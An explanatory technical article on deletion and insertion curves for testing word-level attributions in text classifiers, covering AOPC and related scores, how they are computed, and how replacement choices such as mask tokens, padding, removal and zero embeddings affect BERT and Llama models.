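# Deletion curves and the choice of replacement token in testing text attributions

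## What the test measures and how it moved from images to text

A deletion curve is a graph for checking an explanation of a machine-learning model's output. The explanation, called an attribution, gives each piece of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. A researcher removes the highest-scoring pieces a few at a time, runs the model again after each step, and plots the output against the share of the input removed. If the scores are right, the output should change quickly. Researchers developed the test for images and later applied it to text, where taking a piece away is not straightforward. A tester can put something else in the missing word's place, or can cut the word out and close the gap, which is called removal. Researchers call the operation an operator, a modification strategy or a perturbation. Here, *replacement* covers every version of it, including removal.

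### Tokens, embeddings and special tokens

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens (whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary. The language model then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector, often of several hundred numbers. Training usually places the embeddings of words with similar uses close together. Most current models also need information about each token's position, because "not long, just good" and "not good, just long" contain the same tokens but express opposite judgements.

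Vocabularies also include special tokens that don't represent any particular word. BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much of the research in this area, has one token that starts every input and another that marks the end of a segment. It also has a padding token that fills short inputs up to a common length, an unknown token that replaces anything outside the vocabulary, and a mask token that marks the blanks BERT learned to fill during training. The padding, unknown and mask tokens all seem like natural replacements for a deleted word, and testers have used each of them this way.

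*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates token attribution with the sentence "a sometimes tedious film ." and a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Including the opening and closing tokens, there are seven tokens to score. If the model classifies the sentence as negative, an attribution method might give 0.7 to "tedious", −0.1 to "sometimes" and something near zero to the rest (the numbers are invented). A positive score means that the token supported the model's classification, and a negative score means that it counted against it.

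Such scores can help explain a mistake. Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, describes a disappointed review that opens by calling Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive. A neural network classified the review as positive. The attribution listed "funniest" and "hilarious" among the words that favored a positive label, and "disappointment" near the top of those that counted against it.

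### How the scores come about

Gradient scores measure how much the output would change if a token's embedding changed very slightly. An embedding has many numbers, each with its own derivative, so the method must combine the derivatives into one score per token. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) summed the squared derivatives, which discards their signs.

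Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), collects gradients along a path instead of at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline, an input meant to contain no information, to the real input. Each feature's score is its difference from the baseline times the average gradient along the path, and the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the baseline. A feature that equals its baseline value scores zero, whatever its role. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that with a black image as the baseline, the pixels of a black camera receive no score.

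A model with an attention mechanism computes attention weights as part of each prediction and uses them to mix the representations of individual tokens. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered these weights in trained text classifiers and found that the size of a weight is only a noisy predictor of importance. The wider dispute, which *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises, was partly about the finding that very different weights can often produce the same prediction.

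Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). The method needs no access to the inside of the model. It generates many altered copies of the input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. They depend on which copies the procedure drew, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines this among other sources of uncertainty.

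Leave-one-out, the simplest of the five methods, replaces one token, runs the model again and takes the change in output as the token's score. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) measures the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. The method needs one run per token, and because it tests tokens one at a time, it can miss words that give the model the same information. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", for example, replacing either word alone may not change the output.

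Three of these methods rely on some notion of a missing token before any test begins. Leave-one-out and LIME run the model on texts with words removed, and integrated gradients requires a baseline.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Attribution methods often disagree about the same sentence, and readers can't tell which is right by looking at the highlighted words. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Earlier work had often conflated the two. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give a judge who consults a model that predicts reoffending.

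Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring how much an explanation helps its users does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions, but they would be unrelated to the model's reasoning.

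Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model on multiple-choice reading comprehension, where it reached 65.7% accuracy, and then blanked out the questions. The model kept its original answer in 64.0% of cases. A faithful attribution for this model would therefore often have to give the question little weight, even though most human annotators would call it essential.

Researchers have no correct attribution to compare against, so they check an attribution against the model's behaviour. An attribution that ranks "tedious" first implies that the output depends on that word, so the deletion test removes it and measures the change in the output. A fall in the output means little by itself, because most predictions weaken once enough of the text is gone. Testers therefore usually repeat the procedure with tokens deleted in random order and compare the results.

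The test assumes that some parts of an input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg state both claims but are careful not to endorse them. The review with "dull" and "tedious" is a counterexample to the second claim.

### From image regions to words

The test developed directly from an experiment on black-and-white images in which researchers flipped individual pixels. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues extended it to colour photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by attribution score, and overwrote them with random pixel values, starting with the most relevant. After 100 squares they had replaced 15.7% of the image. They summarised each curve as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall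 in the classifier's score across the replacement steps.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer, gave the best results on all three collections of photographs. Gradient scores did worse, and on one collection they did worse than a random ordering. Samek and colleagues thought this was because the photographs differed from the ones the classifier was trained on.

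They chose random pixels deliberately, because they did not want the result to depend on one specialised way of removing information. In their view, a region is relevant if overwriting it in arbitrary ways lowers the score.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the best-known form of the test, a pair of curves called deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the most important pixels first, and a good attribution makes the probability drop sharply. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the most important pixels first, and a good attribution makes the probability climb. Part of the appeal was that the test needs no human annotation. If a classifier recognises a car by the road beneath it, an attribution that highlights the road is correct, but it would score lower when compared with a box that an annotator had drawn around the car.

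Petsiuk and colleagues used a different replacement for each curve. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the image, because restoring pixels to a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, a classifier may label an oval patch on a uniform background as a balloon. They noted that starting from the blurred copy also raised the scores of every method. For deletion, they replaced pixels with a constant value, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

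Arras and colleagues brought the procedure to text in 2016. Their model sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics, taking each post as a row of word vectors with 300 numbers each. They deleted a word by setting its vector to zero. This kept the row's length and the position of every other word, which is about as close as text allows to greying out a pixel. In one experiment, they deleted words from correctly classified posts, starting with the most relevant, and accuracy fell. In the other, they deleted words from misclassified posts, starting with the least relevant, and accuracy rose. Relevance propagation again beat gradient scores in both experiments. Two follow-ups, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (2016) and *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (2017), kept the zero vectors and the comparison with random deletion.

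Earlier text experiments needed each document's true label, but Nguyen followed the class the model predicted. Nguyen also changed the test to delete words from the raw text, so that it would work on any classifier, whatever its internal representation. Besides AOPC over the first ten words, Nguyen recorded the share of a document that had to be deleted before the prediction switched. For a neural network on film reviews, that share was 6.4% when words were selected by leave-one-out and 68.4% when they were selected at random.

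The simplicity of the models may partly explain these clean results. Nguyen's other classifier, a logistic regression, used weighted counts of single words and ignored their order, so deleting a word could not affect its predictions by disrupting the word order.

In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) built the test into a benchmark of seven datasets. They ran it mostly on models that contained BERT, which is sensitive to token order. They deleted the top-scoring tokens and measured the fall in the model's confidence (comprehensiveness), then kept only those tokens and measured the fall again (sufficiency). Average document length ranged from 16 to 4,761 tokens across the datasets, so they deleted fixed percentages of each text, from 1% to 50%.

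Because the datasets came with passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, DeYoung and colleagues could set plausibility beside faithfulness. These are their figures for film reviews:

| Scores from | Agreement with human annotators | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Random order | 0.259 | 0.058 |

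Ranking the three methods by agreement with people gives the reverse of ranking them by comprehensiveness. This is good evidence that the two scores measure different things, but weaker evidence that comprehensiveness measures faithfulness, which depends on what happens inside the model when half of a review is deleted.

By this point, papers that reported a "deletion" result no longer all used the same operation. Ju and colleagues point to two papers that tested attributions on the same collection of film-review sentences, one by deleting tokens and the other by replacing them with words predicted by BERT. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026), Cai, Ardoin and colleagues still described tests that alter a trained model's input as widespread. They also repeated the main complaint against these tests, that the altered inputs no longer resemble the data the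 model learned from.

### What did not carry over

Greying out a pixel leaves the image the same size and every other pixel in place. The neutral value for a pixel is not obvious either, though. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) make this point in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, citing earlier work in which the choice between zeros and random noise strongly affected the scores. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* notes that a black image is a valid input to an image classifier and that people would also see it as the absence of a signal, whereas a row of all-zero embeddings corresponds to no text that anyone could type. The paper still recommends the zero vector as a baseline for text, on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

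Grey is a roughly neutral replacement for pixels in an image, but text has no equivalent. Even "the" carries grammatical information, and a special token has its own embedding, which will affect the model in some way.

Removal avoids inserting anything, but it alters the surrounding phrase. Removing "tedious" from "a sometimes tedious film" leaves "a sometimes film", which is ungrammatical and one token shorter, with "film" now third instead of fourth. Removing "sometimes" leaves a grammatical phrase that is harsher than the original. Ju and colleagues quote "used to be my favorite" from a restaurant review, where "used to" turns praise into complaint. Without those two words, it reads "be my favorite". If the model's output then changes sharply, the change combines the effect of losing "used to" with the model's response to a phrase the reviewer never wrote.

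## Computing the curves and the area scores

To draw a deletion curve, a tester needs a text, a ranking of its tokens, a replacement token, and one number to record from the model's output after each step. This number is usually the probability of the class the model predicted for the original text. The tester records the probability of that same class throughout, even if another class becomes more probable partway through.

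### From a ranking to a curve

For a text with *d* tokens, the procedure is:

1. Sort the tokens by attribution score, highest first.
2. Replace the top token, run the model on the altered text, and record the output.
3. Replace the next token as well, leaving the earlier ones replaced, and run the model again.
4. Continue until every token is gone or the test reaches a preset limit.
5. Average the recorded outputs over the steps, then average the results over all the texts in the test set.

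Testers must decide what counts as one token before ranking tokens. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested attributions for models that classify scanned documents and extract information from them. It replaced whole words, even where the tokeniser had split a word into fragments, and scored each word by the average of its fragments. Under this rule, a word with three fragments scoring 0.2 each ranks below an unsplit word scoring 0.3. Adding up the fragments would give the split word 0.6 and rank it first. The special tokens that open, separate or pad the input were never replaced.

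In step 2, inserting the mask token always produces the same altered text, but inserting a random word can produce a different text each time. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) therefore treats the replacement as a probability distribution, q(x′ | x, S), where x is the original text, S is the set of tokens to replace, and q gives the probability of each possible altered text x′. A fixed replacement is the simplest case, in which one altered text has probability 1.

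If f(x′) is the model's output on an altered text, the average output with the tokens in S replaced is:

```
F_q(S) = average of f(x′), with x′ drawn from q(x′ | x, S)
```

When S is empty, F_q(S) is just f(x), the output on the original text. Now let T_k be the k highest-ranked tokens and R_k the remaining d − k tokens. The two curves are:

```
Deletion curve:    D_q(k) = F_q(T_k)
Insertion curve:   I_q(k) = F_q(R_k)
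```

The subscript q is there because the same model, text and ranking will generally give a different curve for each replacement.

By definition, q changes the tokens in S and keeps the rest fixed. Removing tokens fits this definition poorly because it also shifts the position of every token after the gap.

### From a curve to one number

The area under the deletion curve is the average height of the curve, and AOPC is the average distance by which the curve has fallen below its starting point. If the test stops after L steps:

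```
Area under the deletion curve = [D_q(0) + D_q(1) + ... + D_q(L)] / (L + 1)

AOPC = sum over k = 0, ..., L of [f(x) − D_q(k)] / (L + 1)
     = f(x) − area under the deletion curve
```

The area and the AOPC contain the same information about an attribution because f(x) does not depend on the ranking. A good attribution has a small area and a large AOPC.

Papers treat the ends of the curve differently. Samek and colleagues included k = 0, where the fall is always zero, and divided by L + 1. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) starts at k = 1 and divides by the number of steps, L, which makes every score larger by a factor of (L + 1)/L. When a test runs to the last token, this factor is 1.2 for a five-token text and 1.01 for a hundred-token text, so the choice also affects how much short texts count in a dataset average. Shanklin and colleagues compute the insertion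 area of Petsiuk and colleagues with the trapezoidal rule, which gives the first and last points half the weight of the others.

There is a bigger ambiguity in the name AOPC itself. Some text papers use it for the fall at one fixed share of the tokens, such as the top 20%, averaged over the test texts but not over steps:

```
Fall at k tokens = f(x) − D_q(k)
```

This is the height of a single drop, so it doesn't show how the curve reached that point. DeYoung and colleagues call this drop comprehensiveness when they delete one set of top tokens. They also average comprehensiveness over five shares of the text (1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%), which gives a measure between a single drop and a full area. Edin and colleagues use "comprehensiveness" for the average over every step from the first token to the last. A reader who sees "AOPC at 20%" therefore needs to check whether it means the drop at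 the 20% mark or the average drop up to that mark.

### Inserting the top tokens is the same as deleting the rest

Suppose a tester starts with ten replaced tokens and restores the three highest-ranked. The seven lowest-ranked tokens are still replaced. Another tester who starts from the original text and replaces the seven lowest-ranked tokens ends up with the same input. In general, inserting the top k tokens gives the same input as deleting the other d − k, as Gevaert and colleagues point out. If D_least(k) is the output after replacing the k lowest-ranked tokens:

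```
I_q(k) = D_least(d − k)
```

The insertion curve is therefore the least-first deletion curve read backwards. Sufficiency, the fall in output when only the top k tokens remain, is the distance between the insertion curve and the original output:

```
Sufficiency at k tokens = f(x) − F_q(R_k) = f(x) − I_q(k)
```

Edin and colleagues define sufficiency as the AOPC of the reversed ranking. This is the same quantity that DeYoung and colleagues measured, averaged over all values of k from 0 to d − 1.

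The identity holds only if both tests use the same replacement. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) follows the convention of Petsiuk and colleagues for images, with zeros for deletion and a blurred image for insertion, so its insertion curve is not the reverse of any deletion curve drawn with zeros. The altered input must also depend only on which tokens the tester replaced, not on the order in which the tester replaced them. An infill procedure that fills the gaps one at a time, using its earlier guesses as context, could violate this condition.

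The insertion area equals the least-first deletion area only if both tests run through all d tokens and treat the end points alike. Gevaert and colleagues state that the two areas are equal when the test covers every pixel. But their sums run from k = 1 to d, so the insertion sum includes the output for the original image and leaves out the output for the fully replaced one, while the deletion sum does the opposite. The areas therefore differ by the gap between those two outputs, divided by d, which is negligible for an image with 50,000 pixels but not for a short sentence.

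If the number of steps is limited, an insertion test and a least-first deletion test use entirely different inputs, because almost all tokens are missing early in the first and almost all are still present early in the second.

Some testers combine both orders in one score. Saifullah and colleagues report the area between the two deletion curves:

```
Area between curves = sum over k = 0, ..., L of [D_least(k) − D_q(k)] / (L + 1)
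                    = AOPC (highest first) − AOPC (lowest first)
```

Taking the difference between the two areas cancels out the original output f(x), but not the effect of the replacement, because the two deletion orders produce different altered texts along the way. A random ranking scores zero on average, because the reverse of a random order is also a random order.

### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. A classifier gives the sentence "a sometimes tedious film ." a 0.90 probability of being negative. An attribution method scores its five tokens as follows: "tedious" 0.70, "film" 0.05, "a" 0.02, the full stop 0.01, and "sometimes" −0.10. The replacement is the mask token, and the special tokens at either end stay in place.

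| k | Tokens left after deleting the top k | Deletion curve | Tokens present after inserting the top k | Insertion curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all five | 0.90 | none | 0.50 |
| 1 | a, sometimes, film, full stop | 0.50 | tedious | 0.80 |
| 2 | a, sometimes, full stop | 0.45 | tedious, film | 0.90 |
| 3 | sometimes, full stop | 0.40 | tedious, film, a | 0.95 |
| 4 | sometimes | 0.35 | tedious, film, a, full stop | 0.95 |
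| 5 | none | 0.50 | all five | 0.90 |

The last column, read from bottom to top, is the least-first deletion curve: 0.90, 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.50. The curve rises at its first step because that step removes "sometimes", which softened the criticism. The ordinary deletion curve rises at its last step for the same reason.

The six values on the deletion curve add up to 3.10, so the area is 3.10/6 = 0.517. The falls from 0.90 are 0, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.40, which add up to 2.30, so AOPC is 2.30/6 = 0.383. This is also 0.90 − 0.517. The table below gives every area under the three conventions for handling the end points:

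| Score | Average of k = 0 to 5 | Average of k = 1 to 5 | Trapezoidal rule | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the deletion curve | 0.517 | 0.440 | 0.480 | lower |
| AOPC, highest first | 0.383 | 0.460 | 0.420 | higher |
| Area under the insertion curve | 0.833 | 0.900 | 0.860 | higher |
| Area under the least-first deletion curve | 0.833 | 0.820 | 0.860 | higher |
| AOPC, lowest first | 0.067 | 0.080 | 0.040 | lower |
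| Area between the deletion curves | 0.317 | 0.380 | 0.380 | higher |

The insertion and least-first areas agree in two columns but not in the middle one, where they differ by (0.90 − 0.50)/5 = 0.08.

At one token, or 20% of the sentence, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. At three tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is −0.05. Sufficiency is negative here because the model's confidence is higher with only the top three tokens than with the whole sentence.

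### Settings that change the score

A tester can change all of these numbers without touching the ranking or the replacement.

**Step size.** Running the model after every token takes a lot of compute for long texts. Saifullah and colleagues replaced 1% of the input at each step. If the tester in the example replaced two tokens at a time, the curve would have points at 0, 2, 4 and 5 tokens, and AOPC would be 0.350 instead of 0.383. Larger steps also hide part of the ranking. If "tedious" and "film" were in the same batch, the score would be the same whichever came first. Fixed percentages are a problem in short texts. Both 1% and 5% of a 16-token text are less than one token, so the result depends on how the software rounds.

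Gevaert and colleagues limited deletion to 15% of the pixels because images look less real as more pixels are removed. Saifullah and colleagues continued to 100%. In the five-token example, a limit of 20% means one replacement. AOPC is then 0.40 if the average starts at k = 1, compared with 0.460 for the complete curve. If the average includes the unaltered sentence, AOPC is 0.20, compared with 0.383. A low limit keeps the inputs more natural, but the score then depends on only the few highest-ranked tokens.

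**Probability or logit.** A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Saifullah and colleagues followed the probability of the predicted class, and Gevaert and colleagues followed its logit. If the logit of another class rises, the probability of the predicted class can fall even though its own logit stays the same. Gevaert and colleagues were concerned that following one class could miss a change of prediction, so they also recorded the smallest number of pixels that changed the prediction.

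Even with only two classes, the choice of scale can change which attribution scores higher. In an invented example, a text has an original probability of 0.99. Ranking A lowers it to 0.60 and then 0.20, while ranking B lowers it to 0.90 and then 0.01. A scores higher on the probability scale, with an average fall of 0.59 against 0.54 for B. B scores higher on the log-odds scale (the difference between the two logits), with an average fall of 5.8 against 5.1 for A. The log-odds scale stretches differences near 0 and 1, so B's final drop to 0.01 counts for more.

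Papers do not always make the scale obvious. On a set of small photographs, Zhang and colleagues report average deletion areas as low as −0.899 and insertion areas as high as 1.514, neither of which could be an average of probabilities.

Lower values are better for the deletion area and sufficiency, and higher values are better for AOPC and the insertion area. The description of a score can also be misleading. Saifullah and colleagues compute sufficiency by adding features back, most important first, and taking the area under the resulting curve, and they treat lower values as better. That direction makes sense if the curve records the shortfall from the original output, as in AOPC, but not if it records the output itself.

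Some scores count a rise in output as much as a fall. For example, the prediction gap on important features, which Shanklin and colleagues analyse, averages the absolute change in output after perturbing the top features. Using absolute changes in the worked example would raise the lowest-first AOPC from 0.08 to 0.12 (averaging from k = 1), because the two small increases would no longer offset the later falls.

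To make a single AOPC score easier to interpret, Saifullah and colleagues subtract the AOPC of random orderings from it, and Edin and colleagues rescale it by the highest and lowest values any ordering of the same text could reach.

### Why the scores can disagree

Two scores can rank different attributions first even when the settings and the replacement are identical. Shanklin and colleagues prove this with a constructed model with four features, each either present or absent. The model outputs 20 when all four are present, and replacing a feature means marking it absent. They compare three attributions, each ranking a different pair of features highest. They compute comprehensiveness, sufficiency, and also infidelity, the average squared error when the attribution scores are used to predict how much the output will change.

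| Top two features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 19 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 15 | 13 | 25.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 19 | 14 | 28 |

Each attribution does better on one score. The insertion and deletion identity also explains why 14 and 19 appear twice, because deleting features 1 and 2 is the same operation as keeping only features 3 and 4.

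The example proves only that such reversals are possible. Saifullah and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on documents, using four models and eight datasets, and found that AOPC, sufficiency and the area between the curves ranked the methods similarly. But all three scores used the same replacement for each kind of input, so any distortion from that replacement could have affected all three.

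Zhang and colleagues found a conflict between deletion and insertion scores on photographs. Their attribution method builds a path between the original image and a blank one, choosing at each step the pixels that seem to matter most. When the path ran only from the original to the blank, the deletion area was 0.108 and the insertion area was 0.659. When it ran only the other way, deletion worsened to 0.199 and insertion improved to 1.330. Using both directions gave intermediate areas of 0.159 and 1.056. A method can therefore do well on one curve at the expense of the other, although part of the conflict here may come from using different replacements for the two curves.

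Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why faithfulness scores disagree: researchers might have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, make the same general idea precise in different ways, or measure one agreed quantity with different errors. They argue mainly for the second. Every score they examine compares the model's output on the original input with its output on altered inputs, but the scores differ in which altered inputs they use, which change counts in the attribution's favour, and how they combine the results. A list of important words does not settle these questions, because it could mean that the prediction depends on those words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words are enough to support the prediction, which sufficiency tests. On this view, better measurement will not make the scores agree, and testers have to justify their choice of score by what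 people will use the explanation for.

The paper leaves open whether the reference values that replace missing features are part of what a score means or only a source of measurement error, and suggests that the answer may depend on the setting and the method.

Its main case is lending, where the setting does help choose the replacement. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed finding those reasons by replacing an applicant's details with those of an approved reference profile. Their illustration used a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because the lender has to explain why it refused the applicant instead of approving them. An example in the official guidance also compares applicants with those at or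 just above the passing score. A film review has no approval threshold, and the task of classifying it doesn't determine whether a missing word should become a mask token, a random word or a gap.

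## What each replacement does inside the model

Deleting "tedious" from "a sometimes tedious film ." means running the model on a different input, which depends on the replacement. BERT is a convenient example because the main comparisons of replacements used it.

### The sentence before any replacement

With its opening and closing tokens, the sentence takes up seven positions, numbered 0 to 6, with "tedious" at position 3. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, build the model's input by adding three vectors at each position:

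```
input = token embedding + segment embedding + position embedding
```

The token embedding depends on the token, and the position embedding depends only on the token's place in the input. The segment embedding marks which half of a paired input, such as a question and a passage, the token belongs to. In the smaller of the two original BERT models, these vectors each have 768 numbers and pass through 12 layers.

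In each layer, attention moves information between positions. The model gives each pair of positions a score, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average a set of vectors called values:

```
weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / sum over k of exp(score(i, k))
output(i)    = sum over j of weight(i, j) × value(j)
```

After the last layer, the classifier uses only the vector at the opening token. "Tedious" can therefore affect the classification only if other positions attend to it. In BERT, tokens attend in both directions, so replacing "tedious" can change the vectors at all seven positions. In a decoder-only model such as GPT, tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so the vectors for "a" and "sometimes" stay the same.

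### Removal

Removing "tedious" leaves the odd phrase "a sometimes film" and moves "film", the full stop and the closing token one position earlier, so all three get a different position embedding. The deletion curve can't separate the effect of these new embeddings from the effects of the missing word and the odd phrase.

Some models, such as Meta's decoder-only Llama family, encode the distance between tokens instead of adding a vector for each position. They react a little differently to removal. It shortens the distance between tokens on opposite sides of the gap, but doesn't affect the distance between tokens on the same side, such as "film" and the full stop.

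After removal, the remaining tokens and their positions are still ordinary, and only the combination is new. How new it is depends on the training data. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) used SST-2, a film-review dataset of about 70,000 examples that includes short phrases as well as full sentences. A classifier trained on SST-2 has already processed many fragments, unlike one trained only on complete news articles.

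### The mask token and the unknown token

Putting the mask token at position 3 leaves the sentence length and the position of every other token unchanged. The mask token was also common in BERT's pre-training, its first and largest round of training. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict them. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with the mask token and 10% with random tokens, and left the other 10% unchanged, so mask tokens filled about 12% of positions. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example "this movie is great", with the mask token in place of "great".

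This training makes the mask token a poor way to remove a word's information. BERT learned to turn the vector at a masked position into a prediction of the missing word. When the mask token replaces "tedious", the other positions probably attend to something like a guess at an adjective. If the rest of a review makes the word easy to guess, masking it may remove very little information.

Fine-tuning, the second round of training, turns BERT into a classifier using labelled examples that normally contain no mask tokens. Devlin and colleagues mixed in the random and unchanged tokens to reduce this mismatch between the two rounds. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) leaves the mask token out of its comparison of replacements because the token never appeared in the training data for its classifiers.

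Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the difficulty with an extreme case. Suppose a tester fine-tunes BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and then masks the word. Every altered input is the same lone mask token, so every word's score is the model's output for that word minus the same constant, its output for the mask token. The training data had no labelled example of a lone mask token, so this constant depends largely on factors such as the training settings and the random starting weights. Experiments are needed to measure how much such effects distort real curves.

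Whether the mask token is familiar from pre-training depends on the model. *Improving BERT with Hybrid Pooling Network and Drop Mask* (2023) proposes a version of BERT pre-training in which mask tokens attend to the other tokens but no token attends to them. A model trained this way never learns to use a mask token's vector when computing the vectors at other positions.

The unknown token also preserves length and positions, but it is rare. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, including many word fragments from which the tokeniser can build most unfamiliar words. It needs the unknown token only for things like symbols missing from the vocabulary. The model has therefore had little training on the token, and more of that training involved odd characters than missing adjectives.

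Byte-level vocabularies don't need an unknown token, because they include every possible byte and can spell out any text, and many leave it out. RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT with a byte-level vocabulary, has an unknown token, but ordinary text never produces it.

### Padding and attention masking

When padding fills out a short text, an attention mask (unrelated to the mask token) normally stops the model from attending to it. The attention mask is a row of ones and zeros, with one value per position. A tester who replaces "tedious" with a padding token may or may not also set the attention mask to zero at that position, and the two choices have very different effects.

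If attention to the padding token stays on, it acts like any other token. It has its own embedding, receives attention and contributes a value to the averages that attention computes. Padding normally comes at the end of a text with attention switched off, so training did little to shape that embedding and did not teach the model to treat a padding token in the middle of a sentence as the absence of a word.

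If attention to the padding token is turned off, no other position can use its vector, so the tester could have left "tedious" in place and got the same output. The attention mask removes the word's influence, whichever token is there.

Hase and colleagues implement attention masking by multiplying the weight on the missing token by zero and scaling up the other weights until they add up to 1 again. Here is an invented example for one set of attention weights at "film":

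| Attention from "film" to | Before | With "tedious" masked |
|---|---|---|
| opening token | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| a | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| sometimes | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| tedious | 0.50 | 0 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| full stop | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| closing token | 0.05 | 0.10 |

All the other weights double. "Film" now draws twice as much from "sometimes" as before, although "sometimes" has not changed. Attention masking adds no foreign vector and, unlike removal, keeps every remaining token's position. But the position numbers now jump from 2 to 4, and in training such gaps normally occur only at the end of a text.

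The block has to apply in every layer. If it began in the second layer, the vector for "film" would already contain information about "tedious" from the first, and could pass it on. The classifier must also exclude the vector at the masked position. BERT's usual classifier does, since it uses only the opening token's vector, but a classifier that averages the vectors at all positions would have to leave that one out.

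Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, applied attention masking to Llama 3.1-8B, a decoder-only model, blocking attention to up to 20% of the tokens in a passage. They preferred masking to removal because removal would have changed the positions and required tokenising the text again. In a decoder-only model, however, blocking attention to the last token doesn't remove it, because the model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, and that vector starts out as the last token's own embedding.

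Whether padding is visible to the model can depend on the software. Some programs work out the attention mask from the token IDs and hide every padding token automatically. Others set the mask first, so padding that the tester inserts later stays visible. By default, the Hugging Face version of RoBERTa also skips padding tokens when it numbers positions, so a padding token in mid-sentence shifts the position of every later token, much as removal does. If a paper reports only "we replaced words with padding", readers can't tell whether the padding was visible or whether later tokens shifted.

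### Why zeros are not an absence

Setting a token's embedding to zero deletes the token cleanly in a model that only multiplies word vectors by weights and adds up the results, because a zero vector adds nothing to the sum. Three parts of BERT prevent a zeroed embedding from having the same effect there.

Zeroing the token embedding for "tedious" leaves the position and segment embeddings in the sum, so the input at position 3 is not zero.

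BERT then applies layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each vector to a standard spread:

```
LayerNorm(h) = gain × (h − mean of h) / (standard deviation of h) + bias
```

The gain and bias are numbers learned in training. This step enlarges whatever remains after zeroing. The following invented example uses vectors with four numbers, a gain of 1 and a bias of 0:

| | Input | After normalisation |
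|---|---|---|
| Full sum for "tedious" | 2.8, −0.9, 2.2, −0.1 | 1.17, −1.23, 0.78, −0.71 |
| Token embedding set to zero | −0.2, 0.1, 0.2, −0.1 | −1.26, 0.63, 1.26, −0.63 |

The leftover numbers are, on average, a tenth of the size of the originals, but normalisation gives the two vectors the same spread. The later layers therefore receive a full-strength vector containing only position and segment information, which never happens in normal use.

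Bias terms have a similar effect even on a vector that really is all zeros. A BERT layer computes a value by multiplying the input by a matrix and adding a fixed vector, the bias. When the input is zero, only the bias remains, and other positions can attend to it.

Llama has no such biases, and it encodes positions by rotating vectors instead of adding to them, so a zero embedding stays zero until the first attention step. There, its attention score is 0, but exp(0) is 1, so it still takes a share of the weight and dilutes the contributions of the other tokens. The zeroed position also attends equally to itself and everything before it. By the second layer, its vector is a blend of the earlier words, which later tokens can use. Attention masking avoids both effects.

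### Two meanings of "zero"

Papers use "zero" to mean either an embedding of all zeros or the token numbered zero in the vocabulary. Kim and colleagues compare their method with what they call zero erasure, and describe earlier work as setting a token to a fixed value, zero. But their worked example shows a padding token in the sentence, and the padding token is number zero in the BERT tokeniser they used. "Zero" here is therefore the token's number, and the model looks up its embedding as usual.

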